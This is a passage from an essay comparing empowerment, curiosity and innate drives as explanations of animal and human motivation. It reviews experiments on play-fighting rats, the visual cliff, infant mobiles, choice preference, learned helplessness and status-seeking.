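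One of the researchers, writing in Popular Science, said that toddlers are less goal-directed than people had assumed. Asked to walk from one point to another, they veer off or stop to pick lint from the carpet. When the adult with them wasn't playing, they took about 4,000 steps an hour. Walking this much without a destination suggests that children enjoy either the movement or what they find on the way. Either a specific reward for walking or a reward for information gain would produce this behaviour. Empowerment explains why a child would want to be *able* to walk, but it explains less well why a child who can already reach every part of a room keeps walking around it.

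Cannell concluded that humans clearly learn to stand and walk, and that any inborn bias towards doing so adds to a general drive for control. The evidence fits both this explanation and one in which a few specific rewards add to curiosity. The simulations described earlier don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers gave those agents so much help.

### Why start a play fight?

Cannell described a young dog and a young cat in his home that had invented several games. In the main one, the dog chases the cat, tackles it and holds it down for a while. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog, but it learned that it nearly always lost when they wrestled, and it began ambushing the dog from places where it could escape. Cannell explained this by empowerment. A pinned cat can do almost nothing, so its planner gives that state a low value, and its value function soon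 learns to give a low value to the states that lead to it. When the cat enters a room and sees the dog, it runs to the middle, partly because from there it can jump onto either the table or the couch.

This explains well how the cat plays, but not why it plays at all. Byrnes asked why two relaxed animals with nothing to compete for don't just ignore each other. A cat that only wanted to avoid being pinned could stay away from the dog. Byrnes thinks both animals have an innate drive to play-fight, since animals do it even if they have never seen a real fight and so can't know they will need the practice. Cannell said pinning the cat gives the dog control over it. He also accepted that some of the skill is probably instinctive, and that empowerment doesn't explain why the cat holds back its claws and the dog bites gently.

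Rats can be studied more closely, because researchers can separate how a fight starts from how it is fought. A young rat starts a fight by trying to nuzzle the nape of another rat's neck. The other rat often rolls onto its back, and juveniles do this more than adults. Rolling over leaves all four paws free to fight back but gives up the chance to run away, so young rats often choose a position close to the one that Cannell's cat learned to avoid.

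In 1992, Sergio Pellis, Vivien Pellis and Ian Whishaw reported that juvenile rats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth started play fights about as often as other rats did. When another rat attacked them, though, they tended to use adult defences and rolled over less. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1994 that rats without a cortex pinned each other less than normal, but still made the contacts that invite a partner to play. The urge to start playing therefore seems to survive without the cortex, while the choice of tactics partly depends on it.

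We would expect that pattern if a specific drive starts play and a general learning system improves it. If play depended on detailed predictions of future options, rats that had lost most of the tissue for making them should have lost interest in playing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rats still had other brain areas that learn and could perhaps have made simple estimates of control. Cannell also argues that small-brained mammals depend on the cortex much less than humans do. Rats without a cortex can still move around in ways typical of their species, but he thinks humans have very little inborn motor ability left, so the findings are weaker evidence about children than about rats.

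Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues (2023) looked for the brain circuit behind play and ticklishness in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*. The periaqueductal gray is a midbrain region that also contributes to flight and freezing. They recorded from it while young rats played with a person's hand and were tickled. Neurons in its lateral columns became much more active during both, but this response was much weaker when the researchers made the rats anxious. Switching off these columns with light disrupted play and ticklishness.

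A circuit that is necessary for play might only produce the movements. *Play as a reinforcer for maze-learning in juvenile rats* (1981), by Anne Humphreys and Dorothy Einon, provides evidence that play is also rewarding, because young rats learned a maze for the chance to play. Running a maze isn't part of play-fighting, so a play reflex can't explain the learning. Nobody has traced the whole path from a cue, such as a touch on the nape, to a reward that trains the cortex. Even so, play-fighting is better evidence for a specific drive than flapping or walking, since the animals will work for it and the drive survives such a large loss of learning capacity.

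The evolutionary purpose of play-fighting is much less certain. Lynda Sharpe followed wild meerkats (2005) and found that those that had play-fought more as pups did not win more fights later, which counts against Byrnes's view that play-fighting obviously trains animals for real fights. Rats also mostly bite the rump and flanks in serious fights, not the nape they target in play. Play might instead teach an animal to cope with surprises or to get on with others. This doesn't affect the argument that the drive to play is innate, but it is a reason not to infer a drive from its supposed benefit.

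### The visual cliff

Byrnes used fear of heights as an example of an innate drive, and it seems an obvious one. If the brain has a fixed detector for steep drops, a baby should avoid the first one it meets. If the baby instead estimates what it can do from where it is, it should avoid drops only after learning how its own movements work near them.

In 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published the classic test of whether babies avoid a drop. They placed a patterned surface directly under one half of a heavy glass sheet and the same pattern far below the other half, so that the second half looked like a cliff. Each baby started on a board in the middle, and its mother called it from each side in turn. Of 36 babies aged 6 to 14 months, 27 left the board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled over the apparent drop.

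But these babies could already crawl, so they had had weeks or months to learn. Gibson and Walk got clearer results from animals that can walk almost from birth. Chicks less than a day old avoided the deep side, and so did day-old lambs and goats. Rats raised in the dark avoided it too, but kittens raised in the dark did so only after about a week in the light. Some species clearly have an unlearned response to drops, but these results don't show that humans do.

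Joseph Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian reported four studies in 1992 that count against the idea of a detector that simply matures at eight or nine months. Among babies of the same age, those with more experience of moving around were warier of the drop. Babies who couldn't yet crawl became wary after they had moved around in wheeled baby walkers. One baby, whose orthopaedic condition had kept him from moving around, showed no wariness until he had begun to do so. How long a baby had been crawling predicted its avoidance of the drop better than its age did.

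Babies who learn to avoid drops while crawling don't automatically avoid them when they start walking. In 2013, Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph tested babies at the edge of a real drop, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to go over a dangerous drop, but babies of the same age who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. A baby who feared heights should fear them in either posture. In *Fear of Heights in Infants?* (2014), Adolph, Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argue that babies avoid drops because they can tell what their bodies can manage, and that no convincing evidence shows they are afraid.

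This helps Cannell in one respect, because new walkers know too little about walking to estimate their options well. But babies would behave the same way if they predicted the results of their movements and disliked pain, or if they just wanted to reach their mothers without falling. The experiments show that babies learn which drops they can manage, but don't identify the reward that motivates them.

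They also don't prove that adults' fear of heights is learned. Richie Poulton and colleagues (1998) followed children in New Zealand to age 18 and found that serious falls between the ages of 5 and 9 were more common among those who did not later fear heights. Bad falls evidently aren't the usual cause of the fear. Perhaps some children are innately cautious and fall less, or the fear develops later from something simpler, such as a dislike of the way the view shifts at an edge. For now, fear of heights is a poor example to use in arguing for innate rewards in humans.

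### A mobile tied to a foot

The best early evidence for a general control signal comes from a 1969 experiment by Carolyn and David Rovee on babies about ten weeks old. They ran a cord from each baby's ankle to a mobile overhead, so that harder kicks shook the mobile more. The babies soon kicked much more often, but babies whose mobile moved regardless of what they did showed no such increase. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a specific drive to shake mobiles with their feet, since their ancestors never had to do so.

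In *Meaning from movement and stillness* (2023), Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso returned to the experiment, using cameras to track the foot and the mobile together in babies three to four months old. Some babies suddenly moved much more, as though they had just discovered the connection. The researchers also studied pauses, because a baby who stops kicking can find out that the mobile stops too. Babies differed a good deal in how they moved, which the averages in earlier work had hidden.

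The babies who learned to shake a mobile by kicking may simply have liked seeing it move, so their learning does not prove that control is rewarding. The comparison group can't rule this out, because their mobile moved whether or not they kicked. Those babies had nothing to gain by kicking, whether their brains rewarded movement or control.

Empowerment alone also doesn't fully explain the kicking. Suppose the baby can either kick or rest, and the mobile moves only when the baby kicks. The baby then has 1 bit of empowerment, even while it lies still. If it wanted only empowerment, it would be content to stay attached to the mobile. It would need another reason to keep kicking, such as learning how the connection works or enjoying the result.

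A better test would let babies choose between two mobiles, perhaps by turning their heads. One would respond to the baby's kicks, and the other would replay movements recorded earlier from the first. Both would move equally often and in the same ways, but the baby would have 1 bit of control over the first and none over the second. Babies should choose the responsive mobile if they like control, and have no preference if they only like watching movement.

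John Watson and Craig Ramey came close to this in 1972. They put mobiles over the cots of eight-week-old babies at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Babies in one group could turn the mobile by pressing their heads on a pillow, while a second group's mobile turned by itself. Mothers in the first group reported a lot of smiling and cooing, and mothers in the second reported much less. Movement alone can't explain the smiles, since both groups saw the mobile turn. But mothers' reports are weak evidence, and the babies with control may have paid closer attention to the mobile.

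Babies also care which effect they produce. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns less than three days old a dummy connected to a tape player. A baby could hear either its mother's voice or another woman's by changing the pauses between bursts of sucking. Most babies changed their rhythm in the direction that produced their mother's voice. They had the same control over both voices, so a reward for control can't explain the preference. They had presumably acquired it by hearing their mother before birth.

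Watson proposed that babies smile at a clear connection between their own actions and what happens next because such a connection usually identifies a caregiver. In ordinary life, little else responds quickly and reliably to a two-month-old. A brain could detect the connection by checking whether something changes soon after the baby moves, without counting possible futures. The liking for control would then itself be a heuristic reward, which a mobile on a cord would trigger by accident.

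## Control and curiosity in experiments

Watson's explanation of why babies like a responsive mobile would not cover a taste for control in adult pigeons, which have no caregiver to look for. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, let pigeons peck at two white keys. One led, after a while, to a pair of lit keys, either of which could produce food. The other led to a single lit key. Food came for the first peck after a fixed time, so the second key in the pair gave the pigeons no advantage in getting food, yet they preferred the pair. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, found the same preference in hens.

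Two lit keys are also brighter and more varied than one. *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) removed this difference by lighting four keys every time. The free-choice display had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice display had one green and three red. Only green keys produced food. Both displays used the same two colours, and the colour of a randomly picked key was equally uncertain in each (0.81 bits), but the pigeons still preferred free choice.

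The empowerment formula gives both displays the same score, even though this behaviour looks like a taste for empowerment. With either display, the pigeon can get food or go without, which is 1 bit. If it also senses which key it pecked, it has four distinguishable outcomes, or 2 bits, in both cases. One display has more keys that lead to food, but the spare keys would add to the pigeon's control only if some keys might fail. A simple liking for places with several sources of food, or for the colour that went with food, would produce the same behaviour.

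### The price of a choice

People also like having a choice. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned the brains of people who were expecting either to make a choice or to have none. People preferred the cues that signalled a choice to those that signalled no choice. The choice cues also produced more activity in circuits linking the cortex and striatum, including the ventral striatum, which becomes active when people expect money.

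In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward people would give up to be able to choose. In each trial, a person picked either a "free" or a "forced" option. The free option let them choose between two abstract pictures, while the forced option gave them one picture selected by the computer. Each picture had a fixed probability of reward, which people had learned during earlier training.

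When the best picture in a free pair paid as often as a forced picture, 58 people chose to pick from the pair 64% of the time. They still preferred to pick when the forced picture always paid and the pair contained one picture that always paid and one that never did. Picking for themselves could then only reduce their rewards, and occasional mistakes lowered their success rate from 100% to 98.9%. Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, because training had already shown them what each picture did and the preference didn't fade.

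In a second experiment, with 36 people, the best free picture paid 75% of the time, and the researchers raised the payout of the forced one:

| Forced picture pays | People choose the free option |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 68% of the time |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimated that people were indifferent between a forced and a free choice when the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time, 17% more often than the best free one. On average, then, people gave up some reward to have a choice, but individuals differed a good deal. In the first experiment, the behaviour of 28% of people fitted a model that gives weight to the worst possible outcome of a free choice, and these people took the free option less often as the consequences of a mistake got worse.

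A third experiment tested whether control explained people's preference. When someone selected a picture, the computer sometimes swapped it for the other one. With no swaps, the selection gave 1 bit of control over which picture appeared. Swapping 15% of the time reduced this to 0.39 bits, and swapping 30% of the time reduced it to 0.12. A preference that tracked empowerment should have nearly vanished. The actual preference started at 69% and fell by 2.4 and then 5.4 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

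These people seem to have valued choosing itself, with little regard for how much their choice affected the outcome. Swaps did not reduce their expected reward, because all the pictures paid equally often, but that does not reconcile the result with empowerment, which counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they pay. People were somewhat sensitive to control, since those who had just taken the forced option returned to the free one less often when swaps were common.

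### Slot machines with different odds

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, came closer to measuring a preference for empowerment itself. They asked 24 students to imagine playing four slot machines. Two machines produced a green token 70% of the time and a red one otherwise. The other two produced blue tokens instead of green, with the same odds. Before each round of six plays, the student chose one of two rooms, each with two machines, and had to stay there for the round.

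The student could influence the colour of the token only if the two machines in a room had different odds. Mistry and Liljeholm call the difference between the machines' results instrumental divergence. Their formula gives the mutual information between machine and token for someone who plays both machines equally often, which is 0 bits when the odds are the same and 0.7 bits when they differ. Because the odds are symmetrical, playing the machines equally often maximises this mutual information, so the one-step empowerment of a room with different odds is also 0.7 bits.

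When both rooms paid the same on average, the students chose the room with different machines more often than chance would predict. That room also offered more colours, so in a second experiment, with another 24 students, the computer played in one of the two rooms and alternated between its machines. Students no longer favoured the room with different machines when the computer would play there, even though they would have seen just as many colours. A liking for variety therefore doesn't explain the preference.

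Mistry and Liljeholm also suggest that students gave up money for control, but their figures don't establish this. The money was imaginary. In some rounds, tokens had unequal values, so one kind of machine was worth $2.30 a play and the other $1.60. Mistry and Liljeholm valued a room with one of each at $1.95, the average, and a room with two good machines at $2.30. But anyone who always used the better machine would make $2.30 a play in either room. Students showed no significant preference between these rooms, as we would expect if they cared only about money. They did prefer the mixed room to a room with two bad machines, where they could make only $1.60 a play.

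Even the preference in the equal-pay rounds has a possible financial explanation. Token values changed about every fourth round, always after the student had committed to a room. If the values became unequal, a student with different machines could switch to the better one, while a student with identical machines had no better one to switch to. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might shrink or disappear if values never changed.

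In 2020, Kaitlyn Norton and Mimi Liljeholm looked for a corresponding signal in the brain. A model that treated divergence as an extra reward predicted people's choices of room better than one based only on money. Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex rose with the combined value. This is close to the recording needed to test the computation claim, but the signal reflected money and control together, and the task again gave people reason to expect that control would be useful.

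Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, used real money and set the payoffs so that rooms with more control never had a higher expected payoff than rooms with less. Their 133 participants had all used stimulants, opioids, alcohol or sedatives. People who had stopped for at least three months preferred rooms that gave them control, but people who had used within the past month did not. Both groups earned similar shares of the available money in the controllable rooms, so the difference was not just due to recent users failing to understand the machines. However, participants had to choose a room before learning what each colour was worth, and the instructions told them to pick the one that would let them earn the most, so choosing control was a sensible response. The comparison also can't show whether drug use weakened the preference or whether people with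 a stronger preference find it easier to stop.

None of these experiments shows that a liking for control is innate. By adulthood, people have got something better by choosing for themselves thousands of times, and that alone could have taught them to value choice highly. Researchers could test this by raising animals in cages where choosing never helps and seeing whether they still prefer to choose.

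### Control over shocks

The best evidence that brains detect control comes from research on learned helplessness, which began with electric shocks to dogs in the 1960s. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier compared three groups. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received identical shocks, which ended when its partner pressed the panel. The third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable to control the earlier shocks failed to learn this, while the others learned it easily.

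Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. An animal controls an outcome if the outcome is more or less likely when it acts than when it doesn't. If acting and not acting are its only options, its empowerment over the outcome is zero exactly when the two probabilities are equal. If turning a wheel ends a shock 90% of the time, and the shock would otherwise have ended by then 10% of the time, the rat has 0.53 bits of control, as with the lamps and the loose wire. A circuit that compares the two probabilities would therefore do the simplest part of an empowerment calculation.

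Maier and Seligman reversed much of their explanation in 2016. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the revised account, which rests mainly on experiments in which rats can end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this makes an animal passive and fearful without it having to learn that it is helpless. If the animal has control, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the serotonin neurons. The raphe nucleus probably can't detect control itself, since it has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and lacks the necessary signals about movement and touch.

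In 2005, José Amat, Maier and colleagues temporarily silenced a region of the cortex in rats while the rats had control over shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they behaved like rats that had never had control. So the region is needed for control to protect the animal, but not for learning to escape. The human evidence is consistent with this. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, associate perceived control with more activity in the prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus.

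This is a dedicated mechanism for detecting control, which a strict theory of sensory cues would not predict. But it seems to have a narrower purpose than an empowerment drive. Baratta and colleagues report that shocks a rat can end reduce its liking for sugar water and its daily running, and raise its stress hormones, as much as shocks it can't end. Control prevents some effects of the shocks but doesn't make the whole experience less bad. The detector also only needs to compare what happens with and without a single act, which it could do without estimating how many futures the rat can reach. A rat could have such a detector and never seek control when nothing is hurting it.

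### Other general rewards

Cannell was more confident that brains reward information gain than that they reward empowerment. If an agent's beliefs before an observation are p and its beliefs afterwards are q, its information gain is

IG = Σ<sub>m</sub> q(m) log<sub>2</sub> [q(m)/p(m)],

where m runs over the possibilities it is considering. Suppose a child knows that a box contains one of four toys, each equally likely. Opening the box gives 2 bits. Opening it again gives none.

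Surprise differs from information gain because an unlikely event is surprising even if it teaches nothing. Someone who knows that a die is fair will learn nothing from another roll, but every roll is somewhat surprising. An agent that sought surprise could therefore keep rolling dice indefinitely, while one that sought information gain would stop once it understood them.

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's predictions have been improving, measured, for example, as its average error ten minutes ago minus its average error now. It is easier to compute than information gain, since the agent only has to record its errors. In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people divide their time between several tasks, one of which was impossible to learn. Models that included learning progress predicted people's choices best, though people also avoided tasks they found too easy.

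The maximum occupancy principle, mentioned earlier, rewards an agent for varying what it does and where it ends up. In Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues' *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> E[H(A<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) + αH(S<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)].

The first entropy is high when the agent's choice of action is unpredictable, and the second is high when the result of the action is unpredictable. γ is again the discount factor, and α sets the weight of unpredictable results. Empowerment, in contrast, falls when results become less predictable.

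A child with four toys could find each of these rewards pulling in a different direction. (The figures for the ball launcher are invented, and α is 1.)

| Toy | Empowerment | Information gain from the next go | Recent learning progress | Occupancy, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight buttons that each light their own lamp, which the child knows well | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Unopened box with one of four toys inside | 0 | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
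| Launcher with one lever, whose landing spot the child is learning to predict | 0 | 0.1 bits | Error down from 20 cm to 15 cm | 1 bit |
| Eight buttons that light lamps at random, as the child knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 bits |

A child who wanted only empowerment would stay with the reliable buttons, while one who sought information gain would choose the box. A child who followed learning progress would keep firing the launcher, and one who maximised occupancy would play with the random lamps. The table covers only one step. Over a longer period, a child who could walk between the toys would have all of them as options, and the rewards would differ less.

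Simulated agents differ in the same way. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* reports simulations of a pole on a cart and a small grid. Agents that sought empowerment kept to a few states and actions, while those that maximised occupancy moved around in ways that resembled dancing. Moreno-Bote and colleagues think that real animals behave more like the agents that maximised occupancy. Rats will leave a home cage with free food to explore a maze, and zebrafish keep swimming even when every place is equally rewarding. Toddlers who wander around a familiar room also fit occupancy maximisation better than empowerment.

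Moreno-Bote and colleagues go further and argue that all behaviour must serve one general motivation. They say that if thirst and hunger compete, a higher goal must decide between them, and that without a single goal at the top, we would need an endless series of higher ones. But competing drives don't require a higher goal. In the weighted sum described earlier, the body's state sets the weights, which serve no further goal, and the animal takes the action with the highest score.

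The principle may also depend on more inborn knowledge than it appears. An occupancy-maximising agent avoids death because a dead agent can no longer choose actions. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this amounts to a survival instinct hidden in how the designer divides the system into states and actions. A young animal would have to learn or inherit some knowledge of which situations are fatal. It would also need this knowledge to estimate its empowerment.

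### Which reward explores best?

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated environments that varied in size, randomness and layout. Each agent started with no knowledge of its environment, built a world model from experience, and planned its actions to collect its assigned reward. The rewards included novelty, surprise, information gain, occupancy and a version of empowerment that the agent calculated from its own model. The researchers measured how quickly agents found every state, how accurate their models became, and how evenly they kept visiting the states.

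With few exceptions, information gain was best for finding states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. A mixture of the two came close to the best performance on all three measures and did very well at collecting ordinary rewards. It is not surprising that empowerment didn't come first in these tests, since Salge and colleagues never intended it to drive exploration. But the results do make curiosity a better candidate than empowerment for the general part of an infant's reward function, at least at the start, when an infant mostly has to learn.

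The results also depended heavily on the environment. Gruaz and colleagues point out that this could explain why different experiments on people have supported novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment. People may use different signals in different tasks, or a mixture of signals, different parts of which show up in different experiments. Curiosity is strong enough to compete with other drives. Gruaz and colleagues mention people who risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys that gave up juice to find out sooner what reward was coming.

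### Empowerment in video games

The most direct evidence for empowerment in human exploration comes from the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine things to make up to 720 objects, such as steam from water and fire. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Franziska Brändle, Eric Schulz and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 players. People tended to try combinations that were likely to work, and they also favoured those likely to produce something they could use to make many other things.

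Brändle and colleagues called this preference empowerment, but they measured something simpler than channel capacity. They scored an object roughly by how many further objects it could help make. The game has no noise, so counting outcomes is reasonable. However, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes a player can reach from the whole collection. Going from 100 reachable objects to 110 adds only 0.14 bits, and an object that can make ten things adds nothing if the player could already make them in other ways.

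Planning ahead could also explain the players' preference. The aim of the game is to discover objects, and a player who wants to discover as many as possible should start with those that lead to the most others. That player would choose the same combinations as one who found having options rewarding in itself.

To see where the preference came from, the researchers gave other people a version without recognisable meanings, and the preference disappeared. Players had evidently used their knowledge of the world to guess what would be useful. Someone who knows what people do with tools will expect a tool to lead to more new objects than a puddle would. This fits the view that an empowerment estimate can only be as good as the world model behind it. It also implies that the players' apparent drive for options relied on years of experience that an infant doesn't have.

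For *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), Brendon Matusch, Jimmy Ba and Danijar Hafner recorded seven artificial agents playing three Atari games and Minecraft, and calculated how much empowerment, information gain and variety of input each agent had achieved. They also measured how closely the situations each agent visited matched those in recordings of people playing. All three quantities correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than with the game's score. Variety and information gain also correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than the score did, but empowerment did not.

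In *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), Yuqing Du, Alison Gopnik and colleagues had children, adults and artificial agents play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which players gather wood and stone, make tools and fight monsters. Among people, progress in the game correlated consistently with empowerment and with the variety of situations visited, but not with information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Du and colleagues suggest that variety is a better guide early on and empowerment a better guide later. They also found preliminary signs that children explored better when they talked to themselves about their goals.

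The two studies' findings on information gain seem to conflict, but Matusch and colleagues measured how human-like an agent's play was, while Du and colleagues measured how far a player got. Both findings can be true, because a player can explore in a human-like way without getting far.

### Why correlations are not enough

In Crafter, a player needs wood to make a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine stone. Each step counts as progress and also makes more actions possible. Empowerment therefore rises for anyone who does well, whether they want options, want to win, or are following a friend's instructions. A rise in empowerment doesn't by itself show that a player is motivated by it.

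Estimates of empowerment from recordings can also be too low. Empowerment is defined as the maximum information a player's actions could carry, but a recording contains only the actions the player took, which may carry much less. For example, someone standing idle beside ten useful tools has many options but would show very little control in the recording, and could score lower than a busy player with fewer options.

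A better experiment would separate the signals by changing the rules. Suppose players of Little Alchemy discover that tools no longer lead to anything and that mud now leads to dozens of new objects. Players who liked tools for their own sake would keep making them, while those who estimated their options would switch to mud. To separate a reward for options from ordinary planning, the researcher could pay players only for making one particular object by a recipe they already know. If they still made mud when doing so reduced their earnings, this would suggest that options were rewarding in themselves. Even then, they might have learned to value options from earlier games in which options were useful.

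Such an experiment would still not show how the brain makes the choice. A player could choose well by counting recipes, remembering which sorts of object had been useful before, or predicting the pleasure of future discoveries. Finding a neural signal that tracks the number of options would narrow down these possibilities, particularly if disrupting the signal removed the preference but left ordinary planning intact.

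### A river or a brick wall

In the earlier argument about river views and brick walls, the competing explanations were information, options and an innate visual preference. Cannell suggested that comparing a painting of a river with a painting of a wall would be fairer, because neither painting changes or offers a place to go. He still expected the river painting to provide more information, since it contains more patterns for a viewer to learn. He also remarked that a wall with insects crawling over it could be more interesting than a landscape, as it had been to him as a child.

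Options are the least convincing of these explanations. Two flats on opposite sides of a building give their occupants the same access to the river, so options don't explain why people pay more for the one that faces it. The view might remind someone that they could go for a walk, but it barely changes where they can go. The other explanations make different predictions about what people should enjoy looking at:

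| View | Information | Options | Habitat cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| River a short walk away | High | High | High |
| Same river behind a locked fence | High | Low | High |
| Photograph of the river after a year on the wall | Low | Low | High |
| Brick wall covered in ants | High | Low | Low |

If people grow tired of the photograph but keep watching the ants, that supports the information explanation. If they still like the photograph after a year, something else must be maintaining the preference. That cause need not be innate, because an adult may associate rivers with holidays. Testing young children who have rarely seen a river would be more informative.

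Byrnes relied more on an argument about learning than on pictures. An animal in the wrong place may freeze, drown or be eaten, and it can't learn from a fatal mistake. A reward for the look of a suitable place would help it avoid such mistakes and would be easy to compute. This is a good reason to expect habitat cues in animals generally, but it doesn't show which scenes, if any, the human brain rewards. When Cannell objected that people often prefer abstract art or portraits to landscapes, Byrnes replied that ice cream hardly resembles anything our ancestors ate either. That is true, but if an innate habitat cue can make people like almost any picture, their taste in pictures can't be evidence for it.

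### A hundred new tortures

Suppose someone offers you a panel of 100 buttons, each of which subjects you to a different kind of torture. The panel has a lock, so nobody can press a button by accident or force you to press one. Nobody would want this panel, even though it greatly increases your empowerment as the formula defines it, since it lets you bring about 100 new and easily distinguishable futures.

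The economist David Kreps described a different way of valuing options in 1979. A person who doesn't know what she will want later can value a menu by how good its best item is likely to be when the time comes. Suppose she will want tea on half of all evenings and coffee on the rest, and that getting the drink she wants is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0:

| Menu | Empowerment | Expected value of the best item |
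|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Tea and coffee | 1 bit | 1 |
| Tea, coffee and 100 tortures | 6.67 bits | 1 |

Both measures favour adding coffee, but only empowerment favours adding the tortures. Mistry and Liljeholm justify the value of control much as Kreps does. They point out that someone who wants food now may want water later, and so benefits from being able to get either. This reasoning gives no value to options that nobody will ever want.

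Adding a dislike of pain to the reward function doesn't solve the problem. You feel no pain unless you press a button, so merely owning the panel would still give you 5.67 more bits of empowerment. Treating all the tortures as a single outcome only reduces the gain to 0.58 bits. It also requires the brain to treat the differences between tortures as irrelevant, even though the victim would certainly notice them.

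Unpleasant options sometimes attract people. In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave a mild electric shock. All of them had already tried the shock and said they would pay to avoid it, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. Unlike torture, though, a mild shock may be better than boredom, in which case it is sometimes the best option available.

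If a brain estimates empowerment by sampling likely actions, as Cannell suggests, the panel's buttons would hardly affect the estimate, because nobody is likely to press them. The estimate comes out right only because the brain's existing likes and dislikes determine which actions are likely. A newborn would need some of those likes and dislikes before its estimate could distinguish useful options from useless or terrible ones.

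## Status, sex and parental care

Most of a newborn's useful options depend on other people. A baby can't fetch food or a blanket, but it can cry until somebody brings them. Adults also get much of what they want through others, and a respected person gets more help, more allies and a wider choice of partners. It is therefore hard to tell which of the two explanations accounts for the desire for status. People may want status for the options it brings or because they innately like being admired, and both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. Sex and parental care are easier to interpret because they often reduce a person's options.

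### How a child could learn to want status

In the discussion that followed Byrnes's November post, Cannell argued that people learn almost all of their desire for status. The position of a baby's arm is a hidden variable, which the brain has to infer from sensations. If the brain rewards control, the baby learns to change such variables. A parent's belief that the child is hungry, or has earned a treat, is another hidden variable, and it greatly affects what happens to the child. According to Cannell, the learning signal is the same for arms and beliefs, so the child tries to control both. In the process she learns that other people have minds of their own and picks up some practical strategy. All of this ends up in her value function, so as an adult she wants respect without thinking about what it is for.

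*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* cites Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) in support of the link between influence and empowerment. They rewarded artificial agents for influencing one another. An agent received a larger reward when its action had more effect on what another agent did next, and groups of these agents learned to coordinate better. But the researchers specified the social reward in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general reward for control would develop into a social one.

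Control over someone's opinion also differs from being well thought of. A child who can reliably either please her mother by smiling or leave her indifferent has 1 bit of control over her mother's mood, and so does a child who can reliably either annoy her mother with a tantrum or leave her indifferent. The two abilities are therefore worth the same under empowerment maximisation. Cannell could answer that a child whose mother is pleased with her will have more freedom later. That is plausible, but the child would then want approval only as a means to freedom, and she should lose interest in it after learning that it brings none.

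### Five kinds of evidence

Byrnes believes that part of the desire for status is innate. He thought status-seeking passed four of his five tests for an innate drive: it appears early, its benefits arrive late, it is heritable, and people do it even where it gains them nothing. The fifth test is whether there is a specific involuntary reaction or a trigger in the brain. Byrnes knew of no brain region where stimulation makes people feel high in status.

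Byrnes started with heritability, arguing that if people wanted status only because it helps with almost any goal, it would be odd for some to want it much more than others. He believed these differences depend on genetic factors, including sex, and hardly at all on family upbringing or intelligence.

Good twin studies of the desire for status itself are scarce. Auke Tellegen and colleagues (1988) studied a related trait, social potency, in 402 pairs of twins, 71 of which had grown up apart. People with high scores describe themselves as persuasive and enjoy leading and being noticed. The researchers attributed about half the variation to genes. However, the trait combines wanting influence with being good at getting it.

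Heritability is also weak evidence for a dedicated drive. Robert Plomin and colleagues (1990) found that genes influence how much television young children watch, but nobody thinks evolution produced a drive to watch television, so the genes must act through something more general. For status, Cannell suggests that genes may act through the weights on curiosity and control. Differences in these weights could leave one child absorbed in how things work and another worried about what people think of her.

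Twin studies could test his reply. If a general weight on control explains the differences, people who crave admiration should also tend to crave control over machines, money and their own timetables, and largely the same genes should influence all these cravings. If some genetic influence is specific to wanting admiration, Byrnes's explanation looks better. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes separate innate drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. A single weight on control would not easily make one person want affection and another want to be feared, although a strong child might learn that threats work.

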